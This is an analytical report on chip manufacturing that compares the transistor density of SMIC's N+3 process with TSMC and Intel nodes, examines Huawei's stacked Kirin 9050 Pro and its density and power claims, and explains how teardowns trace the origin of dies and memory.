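Ahmad and Wagner published the most detailed public measurements of N+3 in June 2026. As a control, they also took apart a MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. The same laboratory measured both chips in the same way, so an error in its methods would probably affect both and largely cancel out in the comparison.

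The gate pitch was 57 nm on both chips. The cell height was 228 nm on SMIC's N+3, in all three types of processor core examined, and 240 nm on TSMC's N6. The fins were 30 to 32 nm apart on N+3 and 34 nm apart on N6. From these measurements, Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6.

The control also shows roughly how large the errors are. Its gate pitch and cell height match Angstronomics' figures for TSMC's N7, and N6 is supposed to have kept N7's pitches, so the two measurements that matter most for density look sound. Other measurements are less exact. The team measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, while the usual published figure for N7 is 33 nm. It also measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm where it expected 40 nm, and it suspects that the wires in that area were unusually sparse. Ahmad and Wagner advise treating the finest measurements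 of fin shape as approximate because they come from only a handful of cuts.

SMIC's lead in density is small enough for such errors to matter. The two gate pitches are equal, so the whole 5 percent difference comes from 12 nm of cell height. If the team had measured N+3's cells 2 percent too short and N6's 2 percent too tall, the true lead would be about 1 percent. It's safe to put the two processes in the same class, but the evidence that N+3 is denser than N6 is weaker.

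N+3 and N6 differ more in how hard they are to manufacture. A single DUV exposure can print wires with a spacing of about 80 nm at best, twice the half-pitch limit of 40 nm. To make finer wires, a factory can print coarse lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which halves the spacing to roughly 40 nm. N+3's M1 and M2 wires, at 38 and 40 nm, are at this limit. Its M0 wires are 32.5 nm apart, so SMIC apparently repeated the coating step to get four lines from each original one. Ahmad and Wagner found a sign of this repetition in the wires' widths, which alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. TSMC's lowest wires on N6 need the coating step only once.

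Ahmad and Wagner say they can distinguish double from quadruple patterning in the images, but can't tell which wavelength of light the factory used. The conclusion that SMIC made N+3 without EUV rests partly on these patterns, which are what one would expect from a factory with only DUV machines, and partly on ASML being unable to ship EUV machines to China. China has its own experimental EUV machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Notebookcheck's *Kirin 9030 Pro teardown reveals China's new playbook for advanced chipmaking*.

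### Working out the density

Nobody counted the transistors in a square millimetre of the Kirin 9030. The figure of 113.4 million is a Bohr density, an estimate that uses the sizes of two very common cells. One is a NAND gate with two inputs, a simple circuit that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and has extra parts for testing the chip. Bohr's formula, which New Electronics' *Intel fellow calls for standardised density metric* also prints, is

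density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs. Bohr rejected dividing a chip's transistor count by its area because the result depends heavily on design choices, such as how much memory the chip has.

His definition gives the NAND gate four transistors but doesn't fix the number in the flip-flop or the width of either cell. Angstronomics assumes that the NAND gate is 3 gate pitches wide and that the flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide. The formula then becomes

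density = 0.6 × 4 ÷ (3 × pitch × height) + 0.4 × 32 ÷ (19 × pitch × height)

For N+3, the NAND gate has an area of 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 nm². Four transistors in that area make 102.6 million per square millimetre. The flip-flop has an area of 19 × 57 × 228 = 246,924 nm², and its 32 transistors make 129.6 million per square millimetre. The weighted average is

0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4

The same calculation with a cell height of 240 nm gives a density of 107.7 for N6. The cell widths and transistor counts are inferred, not measured on these chips, but they reproduce both densities from Ahmad and Wagner to the last decimal place, so SemiAnalysis almost certainly used the same values.

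Other analysts make different assumptions. Jones uses the same widths but counts 36 transistors in the flip-flop, which raises N+3's density to 119.9 million and N6's to 113.9 million but leaves SMIC's lead at 5 percent. Taking N+3's density from one analyst and N6's from another could inadvertently more than double that lead.

Cell widths can change while every pitch stays the same. Neighbouring cells need a gap to isolate them electrically, and TSMC's N7 uses a wider gap than N6, which makes each cell one gate pitch wider. N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6, but its density is only 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC raised density by 19 percent in N6 by narrowing the gap.

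Photographs of whole dies allow a rough check of the Bohr density. Ahmad and Wagner's percentages imply that N+2 had a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. If its cells were as many gate pitches wide as N+3's, its density was 92.8 million transistors per square millimetre, and the same logic should take up 18 percent less area on N+3. The medium-sized processor cores in the Kirin 9030, made on N+3, are about 22 percent smaller than those in the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, and have almost the same design. Ahmad and Wagner think that better layout probably explains the additional reduction.

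The Bohr density leaves out memory, which fills a large part of many chips, so Bohr recommended reporting the size of a memory cell separately. Ahmad and Wagner estimate 0.0260 µm² for N+3's densest standard memory cell, which they inferred from a larger type of cell that they happened to cut through. Intel's most advanced process in production, 18A, has a cell of 0.021 µm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, so N+3 needs about a quarter more area per bit.

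### One true number that misleads

The teardown found that SMIC's smallest metal pitch is tighter than Intel's. The M0 pitch is 32.5 nm in N+3 and 36 nm in Panther Lake, the 18A laptop chips that Intel has on sale. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only these two might think that China had passed Intel without EUV.

M0 wires run only short distances inside a cell, and packing them more tightly makes the chip denser only if the cell shrinks as well. Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC reduced the M0 pitch by 19 percent but the cell height by only 9.5 percent, because it used much of the space it saved to increase the number of M0 wires between the power lines from four to five. The extra wire makes cells easier to connect.

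Intel has less need for tight wiring on 18A because the process delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves the front free for signals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* cites Intel as saying that this increases density by roughly 10 percent and allows looser spacing on the front. 18A can also make M0 wires 32 nm apart, but Panther Lake doesn't use that spacing because Intel built it largely from taller, faster cells.

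In June 2026, Intel reported cell heights of 160 and 180 nm and a gate pitch of 50 nm for 18A-P, an improved version of its 18A process, and described the cell options as similar to 18A's (Intel, 2026). With these figures, the Bohr formula gives 184.2 million transistors per square millimetre for the shorter, high-density cells. N+3's density is 38 percent lower, which matches the gap that Ahmad and Wagner report.

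This comparison mixes two cell heights. The 36 nm wire spacing comes from a product built mostly with the taller cells, whereas the 38 percent gap refers to the shorter ones. The taller cells have a density of 163.7 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+3 is 31 percent below that. SMIC is far behind by either measure, but 31 percent is probably the fairer figure for the chips Intel currently sells.

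### Is N+3 a 5 nm process?

The table lists N+3 alongside the processes people most often compare it with. The densities for N+2 and 18A are calculated from each process's dimensions.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | M0 pitch (nm) | Bohr density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 57 | 240 | 40 | 90.6 |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | 92.8 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 40 | 107.7 |
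| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 | 210 | 28 | 137.6 |
| Intel 18A, taller cells | 50 | 180 | 36 in chips on sale | 163.7 |
| Intel 18A, shorter cells | 50 | 160 | 32 at minimum | 184.2 |

N+3 is 18 percent less dense than TSMC's N5, and its density is only about a fifth of the way from N6's to N5's. Jones fitted a curve to the node names and densities of four large chipmakers, which can be used to convert a density into the node name it would typically have had. With his transistor counts, the curve gives about 6.3 nm for N+3, 6.5 nm for N6 and 5.5 nm for N5. The curve dates from 2018, before N5 existed, so even the first decimal is doubtful. Still, "6 nm-class" describes N+3 better than "5 nm-class".

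In June 2025, TechInsights called N+3 SMIC's "5nm" process, but it did not yet have a sample to measure. On 11 December, after measuring the Kirin 9030, it called N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The two December descriptions are compatible, since a process can be closer to 5 nm than its predecessor was and still be well short of 5 nm.

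SemiAnalysis and TechInsights don't seem to disagree about where N+3 stands. SemiAnalysis calls it comparable to N6, its nearest TSMC equivalent, and TechInsights measures how far it still is from 5 nm. The main difference for readers is that SemiAnalysis published its dimensions and densities, while TechInsights limits its detailed density comparison to subscribers.

SemiAnalysis's measurements show that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5 percent from N+2, as much as the cell height. They contradict a December article from Tom's Hardware. *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* took TechInsights' phrase "scaled extension" to mean that the fin and gate pitches had hardly changed since N+2, and that SMIC's gains came mostly from the wiring.

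Western and Taiwanese companies' density claims also need checking. TSMC advertised N5 as up to 1.84 times as dense as N7, from which analysts calculated a density of about 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics measured the cells in images of an Apple chip and got 137.6 million, or 1.52 times N7. TSMC had based its claim on the area of a complete processor core, which lets a company choose a flattering layout. If analysts had compared N+3 with the earlier estimate of 171 million, SMIC would have looked almost twice as far behind.

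Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would need a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm to match N5, which would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The M2 wires would then probably have to be about 35 nm apart, too close for double patterning. They consider each change plausible alone but expect the whole step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. Analysts can check any "5 nm" chip that Huawei or SMIC announces in the next few years against these dimensions.

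### Yield, cost and volume

A teardown can't show the yield because only working chips go on sale. TechInsights wrote that N+3 was "expected to face significant yield challenges". The extra patterning steps make that likely, but nobody had measured the yield, and news stories can easily report such an expectation as a finding.

Differences between versions of a chip sometimes hint at manufacturing defects. Tom's Hardware reports that the ordinary Kirin 9030 has 12 cores and the Pro version 14. Huawei may be selling dies with a faulty core as the cheaper model, or it may be switching off healthy cores to create a cheaper product. The two cases look much the same from outside.

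A good yield for a phone chip would not guarantee a good yield for AI chips, because AI chips have larger dies. At an illustrative density of 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 50 percent for the Kirin 9030 (about 140 mm²) and 14 percent for an Ascend 950 compute die (about 400 mm²).

A teardown gives analysts some evidence of what a chip costs to make. TechInsights has reconstructed the full set of masks for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which analysts could use to estimate how many exposures and etching steps a wafer needs. But the cost of a working chip also depends on the yield, on what SMIC paid for its machines, and on any government support, which leaves no trace in the silicon.

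A teardown also cannot show how many chips exist. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared in 2023, some experts thought it might be a one-off that Huawei and its suppliers would struggle to repeat at scale. *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips* (Lim, 2024) cites sales of 1.6 million phones in the first six weeks. In April 2024, TechInsights concluded with "high confidence" that SMIC had also made the processor of Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70, on N+2. This second teardown showed that production had continued, but the evidence that Huawei had chips in the millions came from sales figures.

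It may also become harder to tell which factory made a chip. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies the process closely, its chips will have the same gate pitch and cell height as SMIC's. A laboratory could then identify the process as N+3 from those dimensions without being able to tell which company made the chip.

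## Density claims for stacked chips

The Kirin 9030 has one layer of transistors, so a single density figure can describe both SMIC's process and Huawei's chip. Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has two layers, and its density depends on whether the area of the second layer counts.

He Tingbo, the president of Huawei's semiconductor business, announced the design on 25 May 2026 at ISCAS, a circuits conference in Shanghai. In a press release that Fierce Network carried as *Huawei presents Tau Scaling Law for transistor density and system performance* (2026), Huawei proposed the "tau scaling law" as a guiding principle for the chip industry. Tau (τ) is engineers' usual symbol for a delay, and the proposal is to judge progress by how quickly circuits respond rather than by transistor size. Huawei said that its next phone chip would have 238 million transistors per square millimetre,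 up from 155 million. It also set a target for 2031 that All About Industries describes as equivalent to the density of a 1.4 nm process.

The same day, He posted a paper on ChinaXiv, a preprint server run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, writes the law as

τ of the next generation = τ of this generation ÷ α

She puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems. Since α varies by product, and τ can be the delay of anything from a transistor to a data centre, almost any gain in speed would fit the law. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, a TechInsights commentary, Hutcheson (2026) found "little new" in the law. The density figures are much easier to test.

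### Huawei's density formula

He calculates density from two of the dimensions that a teardown can measure:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Each gate in a row of cells normally controls two transistors, one of each electrical type, so Huawei's formula gives the density of a layer in which every position holds a working pair. Real cells lose some positions to the gaps between them. The Bohr density accounts for these gaps. Under Angstronomics' assumptions, it equals 1.47 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height), so Huawei's formula gives a result about 36 percent higher for any flat chip. Contributors to the forum SemiWiki use almost the same shortcut as Angstronomics, with 1.48 instead of 1.47.

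Huawei's starting figure of 155 million is consistent with measurements of N+3. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, for which the formula gives 153.9 million, within 1 percent of Huawei's figure. For N+2, with a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm, the formula gives 126.0 million. King of Computer Media's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) lists 126 million as Huawei's own figure for its 2023 and 2024 phone chips.

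Huawei's density figures are not directly comparable with other companies' Bohr densities because Huawei uses a different formula. Comparing its figure of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 with the Bohr density of TSMC's N5, 137.6 million, makes SMIC appear ahead. Huawei's formula gives N5 about 187 million, which is higher than N+3.

Even the 155 million figure is an upper limit. He adds that the Kirin design has an area utilisation of 68 percent, which normally means that cells fill about two-thirds of the space available to them. If it means that here, the actual logic density would be nearer 105 million. Huawei's headline figure matches the measured dimensions, which shows that Huawei did not apply this reduction.

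### Folding a circuit across two dies

Huawei stacks two layers using hybrid bonding, which joins chips copper to copper without solder. A factory first builds transistors and wiring on two separate wafers. It polishes their surfaces until small copper pads lie almost level with the insulator around them, then turns one wafer over and lines it up with the other. The insulating surfaces stick when they touch. Heat makes the copper expand, and the facing pads fuse. The factory then thins one wafer from the back and saws the pair into stacked dies.

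The pads can be much closer together than solder balls. Huawei spaces them 1.5 micrometres apart, which on a square grid gives about 444,000 per square millimetre, or 54 million on a die the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro's. This is consistent with Huawei's statement at an October briefing that there are more than 50 million bonds, as reported in 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. Only 10 to 15 percent of the bonds carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). Most of the others presumably supply power or just hold the dies together.

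LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting circuit blocks across the two dies to shorten the chip's slowest routes. On each tick of a processor's clock, signals leave one set of storage cells, pass through logic and must reach the next set before the following tick. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, limits the clock speed. Much of its delay comes from wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both increase with length, so doubling the length of a plain wire makes its delay about four times as long.

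If half of a critical path sits directly above the other half, a signal can pass through a bond instead of crossing the block sideways. The bond adds a small delay, so He's condition for folding a path is that the time saved must exceed the time added. Huawei applied LogicFolding only to selected critical paths in its first chip. She reports about 30 percent less wire in a representative core and a maximum clock speed of 3.1 GHz, up from 2.75 GHz. She credits more than 5 percent of performance to a method separate from stacking, which adjusts the clock after manufacture.

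AMD, an American chip designer, has sold stacked chips since 2021 (Caixin Global, 2026). Its "3D V-Cache" processors have an extra die of cache, the fast memory that holds data a processor is about to need, on top of a processor that would work without it. In a folded chip, the two dies depend on each other, so engineers have to design them together, and He names the lack of suitable design software as the most important gap to fill.

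Export controls may have influenced how Huawei bonds its dies. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, who says machines for bonding individual dies face strict American, Dutch and Japanese controls. Whole-wafer bonding machines are easier to get, from the Austrian company EVG or Chinese suppliers.

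A factory that bonds whole wafers can't pick out the good dies first, so a working die may be attached to a faulty one, and both are then lost. At the illustrative defect density that gave the flat Kirin 9030 a yield of 50 percent, 55 percent of 120.65 mm² dies would work, but only 30 percent of stacked pairs would. He's paper mentions a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy" in the context of the connections between the layers, so the figure should not be read as the share of finished chips that work.

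### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the chip in the Mate XT 2 on 7 September 2026. On 30 September, the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of the chip's dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 mm². Their equal size fits with whole-wafer bonding, in which every die has to line up with a partner.

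A few days later Geekerwan, a Chinese video channel that tests hardware, published a second examination, based on a chip that a laboratory had sliced open. According to Bùi, this examination confirmed that copper-to-copper bonds join the two dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the execution units, which do the calculations, are on the upper die. The core's caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. The graphics, AI and image processors and the modem also span both dies. The lower die holds the input and output circuits.

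Huawei split its blocks, but mostly between logic and memory. This is less radical than the name "LogicFolding" might suggest, and Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei stacked. The layout fits Huawei's explanation. At the October briefing, a manager named the route between a core and its nearest caches as a typical critical path, and stacking the two shortens it. Photographs can't show how many other paths cross between the dies, because that would require tracing individual circuits.

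Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias, which are easy to confuse with the 50 million bonds. These vias are copper-filled holes that carry power and signals from the base of the package up through the lower die. Designers must leave clear space around each one, and Bùi puts the loss at about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area.

According to IT之家, a social media user identified the upper die as N+3 and the lower one as N+2. This is unconfirmed, and the user worked from photographs of the dies, which can't show individual transistors. The idea is plausible, because the paper by He mentions bonding wafers made on different nodes "in some cases". A laboratory could settle the question by measuring the gate pitch and cell height of each die.

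### 238 million or 119 million

Huawei's 238 million is a footprint density, which divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one. Dividing by the area of both gives the average for a layer:

238 ÷ 2 = 119 million per square millimetre

That is 23 percent less than the flat Kirin 9030 Pro's 155 million by Huawei's measure. Both figures can be true because the new chip contains much more silicon. Its two dies total 241 mm², 72 percent more than the older chip's area of about 140 mm². If Huawei's densities applied across the whole chip, the transistor count would rise 32 percent, from 21.7 billion to 28.7 billion.

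The lower average doesn't mean that SMIC's manufacturing got worse. If the lower die is N+2, its ceiling is 126 million, and the two layers together could reach at most 281 million, an average of about 140 million. In the May paper, He does not explain how she combined the layers, so it isn't clear what accounts for the rest of the gap. The space around the vias is probably part of it. The formula also describes logic cells, so it is a poor guide to a die that holds mostly cache.

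Footprint density is useful to phone designers, who have limited circuit board space, and to chip designers who want related circuits close together. The density of each layer is more useful for judging SMIC, because it depends on how finely the foundry can print. It is also a better guide to cost, since Huawei has to pay for both wafers and for bonding them.

Ahmad and Wagner apply the same method to a competitor's product, AMD's MI450X, a data-centre chip that stacks a die made on TSMC's N2 process on top of one made on N3P. Counting the transistors in both layers over one footprint gives 460.2 million per square millimetre in 2026. They convert Huawei's target for 2031 to the same Bohr scale and get 295 million.

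The AMD figure is a theoretical maximum. It is close to the sum of the Bohr densities SemiWiki lists for the densest cells of N2 (237 million) and the N3 family (215 million), or about 460 million. In practice, AMD has used the lower dies of such chips for cache and connections. The equivalent maximum for an N+3 die on an N+2 die is 206 million, so AMD's lead in 2026 is still more than twofold when theoretical maximums are used for both companies.

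### The power savings

Huawei's best-known power figure changed meaning between the two versions of the paper. In May, He reported a "41% power-efficiency gain". In the English abstract of the second version of He's *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, posted on 3 July, this became a 41 percent reduction in power at equal performance. The later claim is stronger, because a 41 percent gain in work per watt reduces power by only 29 percent for the same work, and a 41 percent reduction requires a 69 percent gain.

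Other data from the July version favour the stronger claim. The power that a circuit uses when switching is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

TechSoda reports that Huawei tested the new chip and the Kirin 9030 Pro at equal performance and an air temperature of 25°C, and that the core voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. The lower voltage alone would cut power by 33 percent. A 12 percent reduction in capacitance, which is plausible for a core with much shorter wires, would bring the total power saving to 41 percent. A saving of only 29 percent would mean that capacitance had gone up.

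Heat was a serious concern, because stacking puts two sources of heat under one surface. Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026) notes that He acknowledged the problem in May. She responded in September, arguing in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) that chips use most of their energy moving data, so shorter wires make them cooler. TrendForce reports measured savings at equal performance of 41 percent for the fastest CPU core, 58 percent for the graphics processor and 66 percent for the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models.

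Much of the NPU's power saving comes from its larger size. It kept the same throughput, 29 trillion operations per second, while its clock slowed by 63 percent and its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. It must therefore complete about 2.7 times as many operations per clock cycle, which requires many more circuits working at once. If its capacitance had stayed the same, the lower clock and voltage would have cut power by 84 percent. The reported cut was 66 percent, which implies that about 2.2 times as much circuitry was switching. Huawei's second layer provided room for the larger NPU, but a flat chip with a larger, slower NPU could make much of the same saving.

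Independent tests support a large power saving in the CPU. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) reports Geekerwan's finding that the CPU uses over 30 percent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed. The 41 percent figure is for equal performance, so this result doesn't confirm it exactly. Geekerwan also found that the chip ran games about as fast as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, a leading Android processor from 2024, and used less power.

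### The 42 percent performance gain

At the September launch, Huawei advertised a 42 percent improvement in performance. According to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), that figure compares the whole Mate XT 2 with the earlier Mate XTs. The headline of *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) attributes the gain in "flagship mobile phone performance" to an "integrated approach", which covers more than the processor.

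The Mate XTs had a Kirin 9020, made on N+2, so the comparison skips the Kirin 9030 Pro and includes the benefit of the move to N+3. The 42 percent therefore includes the effects of SMIC's progress and changes to the rest of the phone, as well as any gain from LogicFolding.

Huawei later provided a fairer comparison. IT之家 reports a 31 percent gain for the Mate 90 Pro Max over its predecessor, again for the whole device. 雷峰网 reports that the new chip's CPU is 25 percent faster and its graphics processor 40 percent faster than those in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Even these chip-level figures include the effect of a new architecture as well as LogicFolding.

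Geekerwan's scores from Geekbench 7, a standard test of processor speed, show smaller gains. Single-core scores measure one core working alone, and multi-core scores measure all the cores working together.

| Chip | Single-core score | Multi-core score |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
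| Apple A17 Pro | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |

The new Kirin is 14 percent faster than the 9030 Pro on one core and 20 percent faster on all cores. The single-core gain is about what the higher clock speed alone would produce.

These scores may be too low. 快科技 explains that Geekbench 7 was not yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, which held down the clock speeds of the larger cores, and that the thin folding phone limited cooling. It estimates the chip's true performance at 10 to 15 percent above the scores. However, if the same software problem affected the 9030 Pro, correcting both scores would leave much of the gap between them. Even with an extra 15 percent, the new chip's single-core score would be well below that of the A17 Pro, which Apple launched in 2023.

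Whether the results look good depends largely on what they are compared with. After the first Geekbench results for the Mate 90 Pro Max, *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max* (Amprazis, 2026) described a huge increase in performance, while DonanımHaber's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max’in performansı hayal kırıklığı yarattı* called the phone a disappointment, several generations behind its rivals. Bernstein, a research firm cited by IT之家, estimates that Huawei's gap with Apple in phone chips has narrowed from about four years to three.

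### The target for 2031

Outsiders have confirmed that Huawei sells a chip with two bonded dies, that its main blocks span both dies, and that its CPU uses much less power than the previous one. The claimed rise from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter depends on measuring density by footprint, and nobody has published a transistor count to check it. The 2031 claim is still a forecast.

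King of Computer Media lists Huawei's planned densities and clock speeds year by year. The Bohr equivalents here are Huawei's densities divided by 1.36.

| Year | Huawei's density (million per mm²) | Bohr equivalent | Clock speed (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 3.1 |
| 2027 | 252 | 186 | 3.39 |
| 2028 | 266 | 196 | 3.71 |
| 2029 | 277 | 204 | 4.0 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 4.3 |
| 2031 | 400 or more | 295 or more | 5.0 |

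Density rises by only 4 to 6 percent a year until 2030, then by at least 37 percent in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner think such a jump would need a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV, or very aggressive improvements to flat DUV manufacturing.

A third layer might be enough for Huawei to reach its target of 400 million, or at least come very close, without SMIC printing anything finer than it does now. By Huawei's formula, three layers of today's N+3 would have a ceiling of 465 million. The Kirin 9050 Pro's 238 million is 85 percent of the ceiling for its two layers, and a three-layer chip that achieved the same percentage would reach about 394 million. A chip that reached 400 million this way would match a flat 1.4 nm-class chip in transistors per footprint, but its transistors would still have the speed and power consumption of 7 nm-class ones.

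The deadline is also unclear. In one passage of the May paper, He expects density to approach 400 million and beyond by 2031, but in another she gives the period as 2026 to 2035. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the July version gives the longer period. According to 雷峰网, Huawei repeated its claim of a density gain for the current chip at the October briefing but did not claim an equivalent process node.

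Huawei said at the same briefing that it already had working samples of the 2027 chip and that all test results so far had met expectations. TrendForce reports that Huawei's test silicon has bonds 1 micrometre apart. A laboratory can measure that spacing once the phone is on sale. AI chips will take longer, as He doesn't expect to use LogicFolding in the Ascend line until the Ascend 990, around 2030.

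## Claims that a chip is domestic

Huawei designed the main processors of the Kirin 9050 Pro itself, but news stories soon made the much broader claim that the chip was free of American parts. Calling a chip "domestic" can mean that a Chinese company designed it, manufactured its logic dies, assembled the package or made the memory inside it. In the strictest sense, it means that Chinese companies did all of this work and also supplied the machines and software for it. A chip can be domestic in one of these senses but not in another, as three Huawei products show.

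| Test | Ascend 910C (samples) | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese design | Yes, HiSilicon | Yes, HiSilicon | Yes, HiSilicon |
| Chinese logic dies | No, TSMC | Yes, SMIC | Probably, SMIC |
| Chinese packaging | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Chinese memory | No, Samsung and SK Hynix | CXMT in some packages, Samsung in others | Not established |
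| Chinese tools throughout | No | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

All three qualify as domestic in design only if the origin of the design software doesn't count, since CSIS's industry sources thought Huawei had used pirated American programs to design its 2023 phone chip. Packaging is hard to check because a finished package rarely shows who assembled it.

Some analysts measure domestic content by value instead. *Huawei boosts ratio of Chinese parts in new smartphones to 60%*, a Nikkei Asia story carried by KrASIA, reports that Chinese parts made up nearly 60 percent of the component value of two high-end phones, the Mate 70 Pro and the Pura 80 Pro. The figure comes from a teardown that Nikkei did with the help of Fomalhaut, a Japanese teardown company. It depends on prices as well as sourcing. For example, if a phone has $60 of Chinese parts and $40 of foreign parts, including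 $15 of memory, a doubling of the memory price lowers the Chinese share from 60 to 52 percent, even though the parts are the same.

### How examiners trace a part to its maker

Memory is usually the easiest part to trace, because its makers sell the same product to many customers. In Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra, a 2024 phone, TechInsights found Chinese flash storage but Samsung LPDDR5X memory. It matched the memory to a part it had first seen in Samsung's Galaxy S23+, which came out in February 2023. The LPDDR5X standard only appeared in 2021, so this memory can't have come from the stock that Huawei built up before September 2020.

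Anyone can reprint the label on a package, so examiners also look for marks on the silicon, which are much harder to fake because the factory prints them along with the circuits. The memory dies that Ahmad and Wagner removed from a Kirin 9030 Pro carry the letters SEC, for Samsung Electronics.

The date code on a chip package usually gives the week of assembly, so the dies inside must be older. If a die shows the year of its design, the factory made it at some point between that year and the week of assembly.

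Marks on logic dies often identify the designer but not the foundry. iFixit's *Huawei’s Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China’s Semiconductor Ambitions* notes that the Kirin 9010 of 2024 has the same model number, HI36A0, as the previous year's Kirin 9000S. Only the revision code changed, from GFCV120 to GFCV121. An expert iFixit consulted found this unusual for a new chip. Judging by the markings, Huawei may have revised an old design, but examiners still had to look at the transistors to work out who had manufactured the chip.

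Two foundries rarely build transistors the same way, even when the spacing is identical. SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 have the same gate pitch, but Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's fins are less rounded at the top and narrower for their height, with a height-to-width ratio of about 9.5 to 1 against TSMC's 7.8 to 1. SMIC also places the electrical contact directly above the active part of the gate, whereas TSMC places it to one side. The fin measurements are approximate, but the position of a contact is easier to judge. Examiners can also compare layout habits, such as how a foundry arranges its memory cells, and the metals in the contacts and wires. These comparisons require a reference sample from the same foundry.

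### The foreign dies in the Ascend 910 series

In 2024, TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that most observers had assumed SMIC made, and found that TSMC had made the logic die. *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*, a commentary from the German China research institute MERICS, called this a clear violation of American export controls. It described an allegation that Huawei had ordered through another Chinese company that was free to buy from TSMC.

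Sophgo is a chip designer with links to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip TSMC had made for it turned out to match the one in Huawei's 910B. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The US added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. By then, according to MERICS, Washington had asked TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm and below to any of its Chinese customers.

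SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through Sophgo. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure, more than 2 million. Teardowns can't show which figure is right, though TSMC's shipping records could. Estimates of Huawei's output depend on the size of this stockpile. Each 910C has two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, which it released to subscribers. The main finding became public in October. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in "multiple samples", along with an older type of high-bandwidth memory. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* identifies the memory as HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix.

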